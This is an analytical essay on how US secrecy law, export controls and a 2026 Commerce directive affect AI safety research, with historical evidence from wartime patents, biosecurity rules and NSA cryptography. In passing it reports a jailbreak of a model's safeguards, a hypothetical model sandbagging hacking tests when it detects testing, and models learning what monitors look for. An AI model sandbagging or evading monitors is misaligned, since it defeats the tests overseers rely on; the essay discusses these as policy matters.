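The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to people who receive no government funding. The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defense agencies. If one of them concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. Someone who knows of the order and willfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison. The owner can appeal the order to the Secretary of Commerce and can also claim compensation.

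The Act could already apply to AI safety research. An inventor who files for a patent on a method of detecting deception in a model, or of keeping thieves from copying its weights, could receive a secrecy order. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run a copy. The inventor can't avoid this by filing first in another country, because the Act generally requires a license to file abroad sooner than six months after the American application.

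However, the system applies only when someone seeks a patent. The observation that a model lies to its testers isn't an invention, and researchers can post a method online without applying for a patent. AI safety researchers usually want others to copy their methods. The Act therefore matters more to companies and university patent offices than to most of the field, though its record elsewhere is evidence of how secrecy orders affect inventors.

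### Export controls and foreign colleagues

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technical information as well as goods. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the person's country of most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Green-card holders don't count as foreign persons, but most people on student or work visas do. If exporting a technology to China requires a license, an American lab also needs one before showing the technology to a Chinese doctoral student who works there.

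Export regulations do not cover published information, manuscripts submitted to journals, or the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A lab may therefore post its results online for everyone, including foreign militaries, but may need a license to give a single foreign employee technical details it has kept private. When an AI lab withholds a result because it seems dangerous, export law becomes more likely to apply to that result.

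License requirements depend mostly on lists of controlled items. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of advanced models to the list. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the entry with a new rule effective November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But BIS can also impose a license requirement on a specific company, immediately and without public notice, by sending it an "is informed" letter. BIS had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip-making equipment and semiconductors to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. In June 2026, Commerce sent one about an AI model.

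### The directive of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carried Bloomberg's account, reports that the letter required a license to export either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

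Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was shutting off both models for everyone, not only for its foreign users and staff, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The letter gave no reason. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said much weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Both accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic's is more detailed, and easier for outsiders to check because several of the models it compared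 were publicly available.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the worry about foreign intelligence services some factual basis. But the firm finds no precedent for using that regulation to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

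An even harder question for the government is whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. A user of Fable types a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software wasn't an export unless technology or source code was transferred. In 2016 it explained that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it.

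The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also argues that the president's emergency economic powers would be of little help, because they contain an exception for "informational materials".

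The government had a stronger case with Anthropic's foreign staff, at least those who work directly with the weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called weights the cleanest fit for export controls, but noted that controlling them could keep some of the researchers best able to fix the government's security concern from working on the model. The same would be true of a foreign alignment researcher at Anthropic, because studying whether the model behaves deceptively requires access to it, just as fixing the safeguards does.

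On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He left the requirement for Fable 5 in place until June 30, when he lifted the controls on both models. Customers got Fable back on July 1, after nearly three weeks without it. According to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported on, Lutnick acted after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

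Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. It promised to share its threat intelligence reports with the government before publication, which gives the government advance notice but no veto.

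A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. Because the controls ended a week later, a court may never decide whether they were lawful, so Commerce could rely on the same legal theory again.

The directive restricted access to models but did not classify research or forbid anyone to publish findings. Anthropic described the dispute publicly within hours of getting the letter and later published its comparison of Fable with other models. The directive affected research indirectly. An outside researcher who had been testing Fable as an ordinary customer could publish existing results but couldn't run another experiment or check a colleague's. This is a serious limit in safety research, where researchers must repeat tests on the same model to find out whether a strange result was a fluke.

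### What would need a new law

The government can already classify AI safety research that it produces or commissions, restrict contractors by agreement, and put secrecy orders on patent applications. It could also put model weights back on the export control list. Mayer Brown suggests using BIS's temporary category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would at least know the technical threshold.

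It is doubtful that export law covers remote use of a model. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the law didn't already cover it. The bill had not become law by November, when BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips anyway. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had pushed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. The new rule deals with chips and servers, so it doesn't settle the question for models, but it suggests that the administration is willing to act first and let the courts decide whether it has the authority.

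The government would need an act of Congress to gain a general power to suppress private AI research, and probably a court willing to uphold a much broader restraint than the one Judge Warren granted in United States v. Progressive (1979). Such a law would be hard to draft. When Congress created the Restricted Data category in 1946, the government already held nearly all the relevant knowledge, which concerned a few kinds of weapon and material. Knowledge about how AI models misbehave is spread across companies and universities in many countries. A hospital deciding whether to trust a model also needs some of the same information as someone hoping to misuse it.

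### The same finding in four places

Suppose researchers discover that a commercial model does much worse on hacking tests when it can tell that it is being tested. This behavior, known as sandbagging, is an especially worrying kind of deception because it undermines the tests meant to show whether a model is dangerous. What the public learns about the finding depends heavily on where the researchers work.

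| Where the finding is made | Who decides on publication | What can come out |
|---|---|---|
| University, no federal money | The researchers | The result, prompts, transcripts and code |
| Developer | The company | As much or as little as it likes |
| Unclassified defense contract | The contracting officer, unless the officer has declared the work fundamental research | What the officer approves, or everything if the exception applies |
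| Classified test | The agency | The parts that it leaves unclassified or declassifies |

The university team has the most freedom. Its foreign students can work on the project, and it doesn't need federal approval before posting a paper. But it depends on the developer for access, and the developer's terms of use may restrict some kinds of testing. Another letter like the one in June could end that access halfway through the project. If the university tries to patent a method for catching sandbagging, the patent office could put a secrecy order on it, but the finding itself would not be patentable.

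If the discovery is made at the developer, the company is legally free to publish it, but the scientists who made it usually are not, because they have signed confidentiality agreements. The company might publish the result to warn its competitors or keep quiet to protect a launch. If it tells the NSA, the NSA can classify its own follow-up work, but the company can still publish what it found by itself. A company that has promised the government early notice, or hopes for quick approval of its next model, may still ask the government before publishing.

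A team working under a defense contract may be unable to submit a finished paper. If the team accepted a restriction on publication, it has probably also lost the export-control exclusion for fundamental research, so it has to check whether foreign students need a license to see the technical details. A university with no such contract could run the same experiment and publish the results immediately.

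Officials have the most discretion over the classified test. The agency could disclose that the model sandbagged but keep the tasks secret, which would warn users without helping attackers. But if even that disclosure would reveal what it was testing for, the agency may release nothing. It may tell the developer, but an employee who learns of the problem in a classified briefing can't simply put it in the company's public safety report. The company's safest course would be to have staff who weren't at the briefing run their own tests for sandbagging and publish the results.

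Government testers also can't discuss a classified finding just because someone else has published it. Information stays classified until an official with the authority declassifies it, even after a leak. If the university posts its paper first and other scientists doubt the result, a tester who saw the same behavior in a classified test may not be allowed to say that the university was right.

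## Which safety information is dangerous to publish?

An agency can keep its own AI test results classified even after a university has published the same finding. Whether it should do so depends on what readers could do with the information. A report classified Secret might contain both a list of flaws in hospital software and the observation that a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Publishing the list could get patients killed, but the observation would mostly help people who rely on the tests.

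### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that publication can't be undone. Officials can later release a harmless result they wrongly kept secret, but once they publish a way to make a virus more lethal, a single reader may be enough to cause a disaster.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain much only if they have the skill and equipment to use a result and would not have found it on their own. Defenders gain only if a fix exists and enough people will adopt it. One of the paper's examples is uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Knowing how to build a centrifuge would have helped a country make a bomb but not design a bomb shelter.

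Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse for publishing that another group would soon have published the same thing. If everyone reasons that way, everything gets published, so researchers should ask what rule they want the whole field to follow. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research is bad for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

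However, they consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and public oversight, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing. They wrote when the main worries were fake news and faked voices. Today's models can do more damage, which strengthens the case for hiding how to build or misuse them. But a lot of safety research is about how models fail, and an attacker often has little use for that.

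### What an adversary would gain

How long each danger lasts is mostly a matter of judgment, because there is little data on it.

| Information | What an adversary gains | What others lose if it stays secret | How long the danger lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy, without the cost of training | The chance to study the model from the inside | Until equally capable models are freely available |
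| Training methods | A faster route to a similar model | Knowledge of how training causes bad behavior | Until rivals work them out |
| Exploits and jailbreaks | A ready-made attack | Warning, and a way to check other systems | Often weeks for software, much longer for downloaded models |
| Details of biological, chemical and nuclear tests | Missing steps, or proof that a method works | Some ability to check the questions and scoring | Possibly decades |
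| Secret benchmark items | Answers to train on | The chance to spot bad questions | Until testers replace them |
| Capability thresholds | A line to stay under | The ability to plan for the line or dispute it | Little danger to begin with |
| Evaluation methods | Ways to get more out of a model | The ability to repeat and correct tests | Probably months |
| Alignment techniques | Safer models, and sometimes more useful ones | Independent checks and wider use | Until rivals find equivalents |
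| Facts of an incident | A hole that is still open | Warning, and data on how often things go wrong | Until the hole is closed |

Developers have good reason to guard the weights of their best models. A thief who copies them can train the safeguards out and run the model where the developer can't see it. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model, whereas a new scientific idea mainly helps strong rivals who can turn it into a model. Training methods are also harder to protect than weights, since an employee who changes jobs still remembers them.

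Stolen weights become less dangerous as other developers catch up. An attacker who stole Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the day it came out would have gained a lead in hacking of about five months at most, after which anyone could download the similarly capable GLM-5.2. Preventing the theft would still have been worthwhile, because defenders can fix a lot of software in five months.

Keeping weights private makes it harder for outside researchers to look inside a model for signs of deception. A company can help by letting selected outsiders work with the weights on its own machines. Companies can also agree on standards for protecting weights without revealing their own defenses, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

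An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Anyone who gets a working one can attack immediately, but programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and many programs then update themselves. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and the public later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. If they never told the public, users wouldn't know how urgent the update was, and other programmers would repeat the mistake.

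A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, often just by wording a request cleverly. Developers can respond quickly when the model runs on their own servers, but the fix may be imperfect. Anthropic's filter for Fable, for example, also blocked harmless coding requests. A developer can't add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak for an open model may work for as long as anyone uses the model. Keeping jailbreaks secret can also leave models vulnerable, because the same trick often works on several companies' models, and a company can't test for one it hasn't heard of.

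Secrecy is easiest to justify for the details of AI tests involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. An expert's test question may reveal which step amateurs get wrong, and the answer may show them how to get it right. Grades can also be dangerous, because a government scientist who marks a chatbot's guess about a bomb design correct confirms what was only a guess. There may also be no equivalent of a software patch for these threats. There is still no vaccine for HIV, for example, so instructions for making a virus that is similarly hard to vaccinate against could remain dangerous for decades.

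Discussing a weapon can also prompt people to consider using it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls this an attention hazard in its March 2025 brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The brief proposes three tiers of reporting, so that the public sees some findings and narrower audiences see the rest.

Most of what outsiders need to judge a test is harmless to publish. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. A report should state, for example, the number of questions, how the testers scored the answers, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how well people did on the same test. These details don't help anyone grow a pathogen. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show it to an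 independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust that body instead of the developer's word alone.

### Security by obscurity

Computer security experts have argued about secrecy for much longer than AI researchers have. They call it "security by obscurity", usually as an insult, when a system is protected mainly by attackers not knowing how it works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that an army's cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. This became Kerckhoffs's principle, the general rule that a system should stay secure even when attackers know its design. Only the key has to be secret, and an army that loses its key can change it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later told designers to assume that the enemy knows the system.

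Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI researchers can learn from this. They accept that hiding a well-made system can make it harder to attack, but think it's a mistake to rely on secrecy. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and a company that hides its design may feel safer than it is. If the design is public, more people can look for mistakes. When NIST holds a competition for a new encryption standard, it publishes every candidate in full and invites cryptographers everywhere to break it.

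Hall and colleagues also cite Netflix, which published customers' viewing histories after removing their names. Researchers showed that they could identify people anyway. Publishing such attacks made other organizations more careful with their data, although Netflix couldn't take back what it had released. The episode is a good reason to publish the flaws in protective methods and to avoid publishing sensitive data on the assumption that those methods work.

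Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't carry over completely to AI, because defenders can't always fix the flaws that critics find. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which no software update will change. AI safeguards are easier to fix than that habit but harder to fix than an ordinary program. Developers can make a model harder to jailbreak, but they haven't found a way to make jailbreaking impossible.

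Weights are another exception. They have to stay secret, like a key, but a developer can't make a stolen copy useless by changing them. So it makes sense to protect them with layers of secrecy that would be excessive for most software. It makes much less sense to hide how well a model's safeguards work, because attackers will test them anyway, while a school or hospital choosing a model usually won't.

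### Secret tests and secret standards

AI testing works well when it is arranged like a school exam, with the questions kept secret until the test but the topics and the passing standard known to developers in advance.

The main reason to keep the NSA's benchmark tasks secret is to make it harder for a developer to deliberately train its model to pass or fail them. Secrecy also prevents accidental training on the answers. If the questions are public, a developer may collect the answers along with the rest of the internet, and the model then gets a high score without having the skill the testers wanted to measure.

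McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a warning about misleading safety claims, but the case also shows why a test should be hard to predict. Volkswagen's software recognized the standard laboratory test for diesel emissions and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Because the legal limit was public, everyone could tell that the cars exceeded it.

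Keeping test questions secret means that fewer people can spot the bad ones. If a test runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to read the questions anyway. Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments with secure testing environments that keep the test data private. Testers can also retire questions after using them and publish the old ones, so that outsiders can judge the quality of the test without spoiling the next one.

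A capability threshold is different because a model can't memorize it. Suppose the NSA announced that its threshold was the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Reading the announcement wouldn't teach a model how to break in or how to hide that it could.

Developers already publish their own thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum calls them a core component of safety frameworks and gives the example of a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) even reports that the lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks. If a government-backed Chinese lab can publish that, an American agency should be able to explain roughly where its line is.

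Hall and colleagues raise a serious objection to publishing the threshold, based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A developer that knew the threshold might aim just below it. But if the developer does so by building a less dangerous model, the threshold has worked. If it fakes a low score, the remedy is to test the model with new secret questions. Hiding the threshold would add little, because a company that wants its model to look harmless can aim for the lowest possible score.

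If the threshold is secret, outside experts can't argue that it is too high or too low, and developers can't plan for it. Keeping the questions secret causes neither problem. If an exact number would reveal something about the NSA's own abilities, the agency could withhold the number and describe the threshold in words.

Evaluation methods are a harder case. The tricks testers use to get the best performance out of a model can also help someone who wants a more capable one. Bucknall and colleagues note that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and that the instruction is now built into some products. A good test of a dangerous skill can also help people trying to develop that skill, because they can use it to measure their progress.

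Without the testing methods, outsiders can't tell whether a low score means that the model is harmless or that the testers didn't try hard enough. To test its o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can make a test more useful, but outsiders can't follow them without good documentation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) adds that testers sometimes work under severe time pressure before a release, which makes outside review more valuable.

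Testers could publish most of the method, including how many attempts the model got and what tools it had, and hold back only an unusually effective prompt. They probably couldn't keep even the prompt secret for long, because every developer is looking for ways to get better results from its models.

### The facts of an incident

After an AI-assisted break-in, details of how the intruder got in and whether the vulnerability is still open could help other attackers. They are dangerous to publish until the victim, and others with the same vulnerability, have fixed it. Other details can usually be published sooner, including which model was involved, what instructions it was given and what damage the break-in caused.

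Secrecy does even less good when a model caused the incident by going beyond its instructions. Other customers may be running the same model, and it could do the same thing to them even if no attacker has read about the incident. They need to know what happened so they can limit the model's access.

Secrecy also distorts estimates of AI risk. Bucknall and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so anyone using them to estimate risks misses the cases that never reached the press. Since March 2025, leading developers have had an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This can quickly get technical details to people who can act on them, but it doesn't directly help a university or small business that uses the same models without being part of the agreement.

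### Should rivals get alignment methods too?

Alignment techniques, which are methods for getting a model to do what its developers intend, are arguably worth sharing even with adversaries. If a Chinese or American developer lost control of an extremely powerful model, people in both countries could suffer. An American method that keeps Chinese models under control would therefore protect Americans.

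*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, uses an example to argue for publishing safety methods. Suppose the United States invents a better way to detect deceptive answers. Classifying the method would give it a temporary safety advantage while its rivals keep using worse ones. If it publishes instead, everyone is less likely to lose control of AI, and the United States can still keep its lead in capabilities. The essay adds that researchers like to publish, so secrecy would drive some of them to work elsewhere.

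The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when, in the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

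The usual reply is that alignment methods often also make models more capable or useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. RLHF made models less likely to produce harmful text. It also helped turn systems that only continued a passage of text into assistants that follow instructions, which made them far more valuable.

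The essay accepts this point about RLHF, but argues that methods lie on a spectrum and that tools for monitoring models or looking inside them add little capability. For methods that improve both safety and capability, it suggests removing the details that improve capability where possible, and otherwise accepting a small downside. This is reasonable, but it contradicts the essay's claim that publishing has no strategic downside.

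The harm may also be greater than the essay acknowledges. An army won't give an important job to a model it doesn't trust. A method that makes the model reliable removes that obstacle, even if the model is no smarter. Bucknall and colleagues list this among the risks of cooperating with a rival, because advances in safety can make a system more suitable for deployment. A perfectly obedient model is also what a dictator would want, which weakens the essay's suggestion that open alignment research would make AI-enabled dictatorship less likely.

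Publishing a method for catching bad behavior can also help people evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that researchers built to write fake news so they could learn to detect it. When the researchers threw out the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A capable model might also learn what its monitors look for without a human attacker's help, because developers train models on internet text, which includes papers about catching deceptive models. This is speculative, but it is a reason to follow Kerckhoffs and publish how a monitoring system works while keeping its exact settings secret, since developers can change those.

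Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can best cooperate on shared safety protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems. They consider joint work on evaluations and infrastructure riskier. They based these judgments on examples rather than measurements. Some of the risks they describe, such as a partner planting a back door, come from working together and would not arise if a government only published a paper.

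How much to share depends largely on which danger seems greater. People who think any developer could lose control of its models should be willing to help a rival somewhat to lower that risk. Those who worry more about what the rival would do with a model it fully controls have reason to hold back methods that make models more reliable. But even they should usually want the rival to have better ways of catching deception by its models. These methods do little to make a model stronger and might persuade the rival not to use it.

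## What has secrecy cost research in other fields?

AI safety researchers have not worked under government secrecy long enough to produce much data on how it harms their research. Economists and policy researchers have measured how secrecy affected the work of inventors and biologists, who have been subject to it for longer. Few such measurements exist for cryptography, but academic cryptographers have dealt with the NSA for half a century.

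### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940, Congress gave the US patent office the power to issue secrecy orders much like today's. The office issued more than 11,000 of them during the war, on roughly one in 25 applications, for inventions such as radar, cipher machines and synthetic rubber. Any one of four agencies could have an invention kept secret, but all four had to agree before the office lifted the order. An official wrote in 1945 that reviewers naturally tended to "play it safe" and leave the orders in place. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted nearly all the orders at once.

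Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this mass release to measure the effects of secrecy. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, because officials had picked out the important inventions, which attracted more interest afterward anyway. He also checked whether longer secrecy had done more harm, since an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years when the war ended, and one from 1945 only for months. Finally, he looked at about 13,000 patents that officials had considered making secret but didn't.

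He measured follow-up work by counting citations, which patent examiners at the time used to list earlier patents that resembled a new one. Among firms without a contract with the government's wartime research office, a secret patent from 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to be cited at least once than one from 1940, after allowing for the difference between ordinary patents from those years. The patents that officials had left alone showed no such pattern. Most of the gap came from citations in patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Later inventors returned to the subject, so the ideas weren't lost for good, but some of the work that would normally have followed quickly never happened.

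Gross found no such effect among the government's own contractors or in the sample as a whole. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers, which may be why secrecy harmed their work less.

Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Gross's estimates imply that a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all made secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the five years after the war than a firm with almost none made secret. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the difference was 67 points. The effect lasted until at least 1960, long after the patent office had lifted the secrecy orders. Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they mostly cut back or redirected their research, because large firms, which can rely on trade secrets more easily, reacted less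 than small ones.

He searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical words from patent titles to find out whether secrecy kept products off the market. About 10% of the words from ordinary patents appeared. Almost none of the words from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. This evidence covers only one company, and its customers may have been able to buy substitutes.

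The policy did keep inventions secret. New words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in books than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped. The study does not show that the country as a whole invented less. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, and Gross says the total effect is unknown.

### Secrecy orders in peacetime

Gross studied research during a world war, which is an unusual time. Patents also did not list citations until 1947, so Gross couldn't see what happened while the inventions were still secret. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) avoids both problems by studying secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000.

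Nobody can cite an invention they aren't allowed to know about, so these economists looked at what happened to older, public patents that secret inventions had later improved on. They matched 505 of these patents with 1,244 others from the same year and field that had received exactly the same number of citations up to that point. The next step in the research had been kept secret for at least three years for the 505 patents, but had been published normally for the others.

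While the orders were in force, the older patents in the secret group received about 40% fewer citations from other inventors, or 29% fewer under a different statistical model. The gap did not close in the five years after the secret invention became public. Hiding one invention therefore seems to have slowed work on the line of research that led to it.

Some people may have continued the work without applying for patents, or received secrecy orders themselves. De Rassenfosse and colleagues looked separately at citations from companies that did no research for the Pentagon and were less likely to expect such orders, and found that those fell too. They also compared the texts of patents, in case citations were a poor guide to who was working on what, and again found less follow-up work. They couldn't observe inventions that never reached the patent office, so the true loss may be smaller than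 40%.

Secrecy orders that lasted less than a year had no measurable effect. At the time, the patent office kept every application confidential until it granted the patent, which typically took about two years, so a short order hid nothing the public would otherwise have seen.

### Anthrax and Ebola after 2001

In the fall of 2001, anthrax spores sent through the mail killed five people in the United States. Congress responded with laws that required laboratories holding certain dangerous microbes to register, and staff who handled them to pass a federal background check. The laws barred some people from handling the microbes at all, including most citizens of countries that the State Department listed as supporting terrorism. Because the laws did not classify the research or stop anyone from publishing, their effects are better evidence about the harm from vetting researchers than about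 the harm from keeping results secret.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. For comparison, they also counted papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which commonly causes hospital infections but did not fall under the laws.

By most measures, the regulated fields of Ebola and anthrax research grew. Scientists published more papers on both germs, new authors joined, and more institutions worked together. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola but fewer on anthrax, although the decline was in work that didn't involve live, dangerous anthrax bacteria. New authors in the regulated fields tended not to stay, which was not a problem in *Klebsiella* research.

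The striking result was the number of papers that each million dollars of research money produced. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the figures, from which the last column follows:

| Germ | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

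The table doesn't justify The Scientist's headline, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, because research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive. If the same general rise affected all three germs, a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola remains unexplained.

Even that part may have other causes. Morse, a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, points out that the study didn't account for the kind of research being funded. Tests on monkeys in a high-security laboratory cost far more than work in a dish. Universities had also begun to charge more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse co-chaired the committee behind the original rules of the 1990s, so he has a stake in the question, but his objections are sound. Government funding for the field also rose sharply after the attacks, and a sudden increase in funding often produces fewer papers per dollar.

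Surveys suggest that the rules burdened researchers. In 2004 and 2005, over 20% of those who worked with the listed germs said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Dias and colleagues heard in interviews that partnerships survived but that sending samples, especially abroad, had become slow and tedious. Still, 93% of researchers in a later survey said these germs should be regulated.

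The benefit is just as hard to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but nobody had kept comparable records before the laws. People with some training can collect many of the listed germs from nature. The Justice Department concluded that the spores in the 2001 letters had come from a federal laboratory, where a registration rule would have done little to stop an insider.

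### Cryptography and the NSA

Cryptography is probably the closest parallel to AI safety. An intelligence agency had most of the experts, academics caught up quickly, and businesses needed to know whether they could trust the products. The agency's secrecy helped the public in one case and harmed it in others.

#### Inventions nobody used

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removed that requirement. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it. Without public-key cryptography, shopping safely on the internet would be very hard.

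James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterward. GCHQ told the NSA but made little use of the idea, partly because computers were too slow. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the concept in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. GCHQ did not make its own work public until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

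GCHQ's secrecy delayed public use of public-key cryptography by only a few years because outsiders soon rediscovered it. Diffie and Hellman also saw that the same mathematics could produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The GCHQ mathematicians apparently had not seen this. Companies then built products on the published methods while GCHQ's discovery remained secret. If no outsider had found it, the delay could have lasted more than 20 years.

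#### Pressure on academics

The NSA was alarmed that universities were now working on codes. In 1977, an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineering society warning that discussing cryptography at international meetings could violate arms export law. The agency said he had acted on his own. At a conference that fall, Hellman gave his students' talks because a Stanford lawyer thought a professor would be easier to defend than a student if the government prosecuted.

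In 1978, the patent office put secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. It withdrew both within months, after the inventors complained publicly. The NSA then tried persuasion, and in the early 1980s many academics voluntarily sent it their papers for review before publication. It rarely asked for changes. Academic cryptography kept growing, so the pressure probably did the field little harm beyond some lost time and worry. But the pressure failed partly because people like Davida were willing to fight it. The record also would not show a young researcher who chose another subject to avoid trouble.

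#### Hidden help and hidden weakening

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the cipher American banks and businesses used from the late 1970s. IBM designed it, and the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, made it a federal standard in 1977 with advice from the NSA. IBM and the NSA refused to explain how they had chosen the S-boxes, the cipher's core tables for scrambling data. Many academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a back door in them.

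Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and found that the Data Encryption Standard (DES) resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack since 1974 and had built the cipher's tables to withstand it. They had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because publishing their reasons would have revealed the attack. The secrecy kept a valuable attack from other countries for about 16 years, while DES users were protected against it. But designers who didn't know about the attack kept producing vulnerable ciphers, such as the Japanese cipher FEAL in 1987.

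The NSA also weakened DES. It persuaded IBM to accept a 56-bit key, short enough for a sufficiently fast computer to try every possibility. Diffie and Hellman warned about this in 1977 and estimated that a $20 million machine could do it in a day. In 1998, a civil liberties group built one for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. Outsiders could spot this weakness immediately because the key length was public. The S-boxes were public too, but the reasons for their design weren't, and academics spent years worrying about them even though they weren't the weak part of the cipher.

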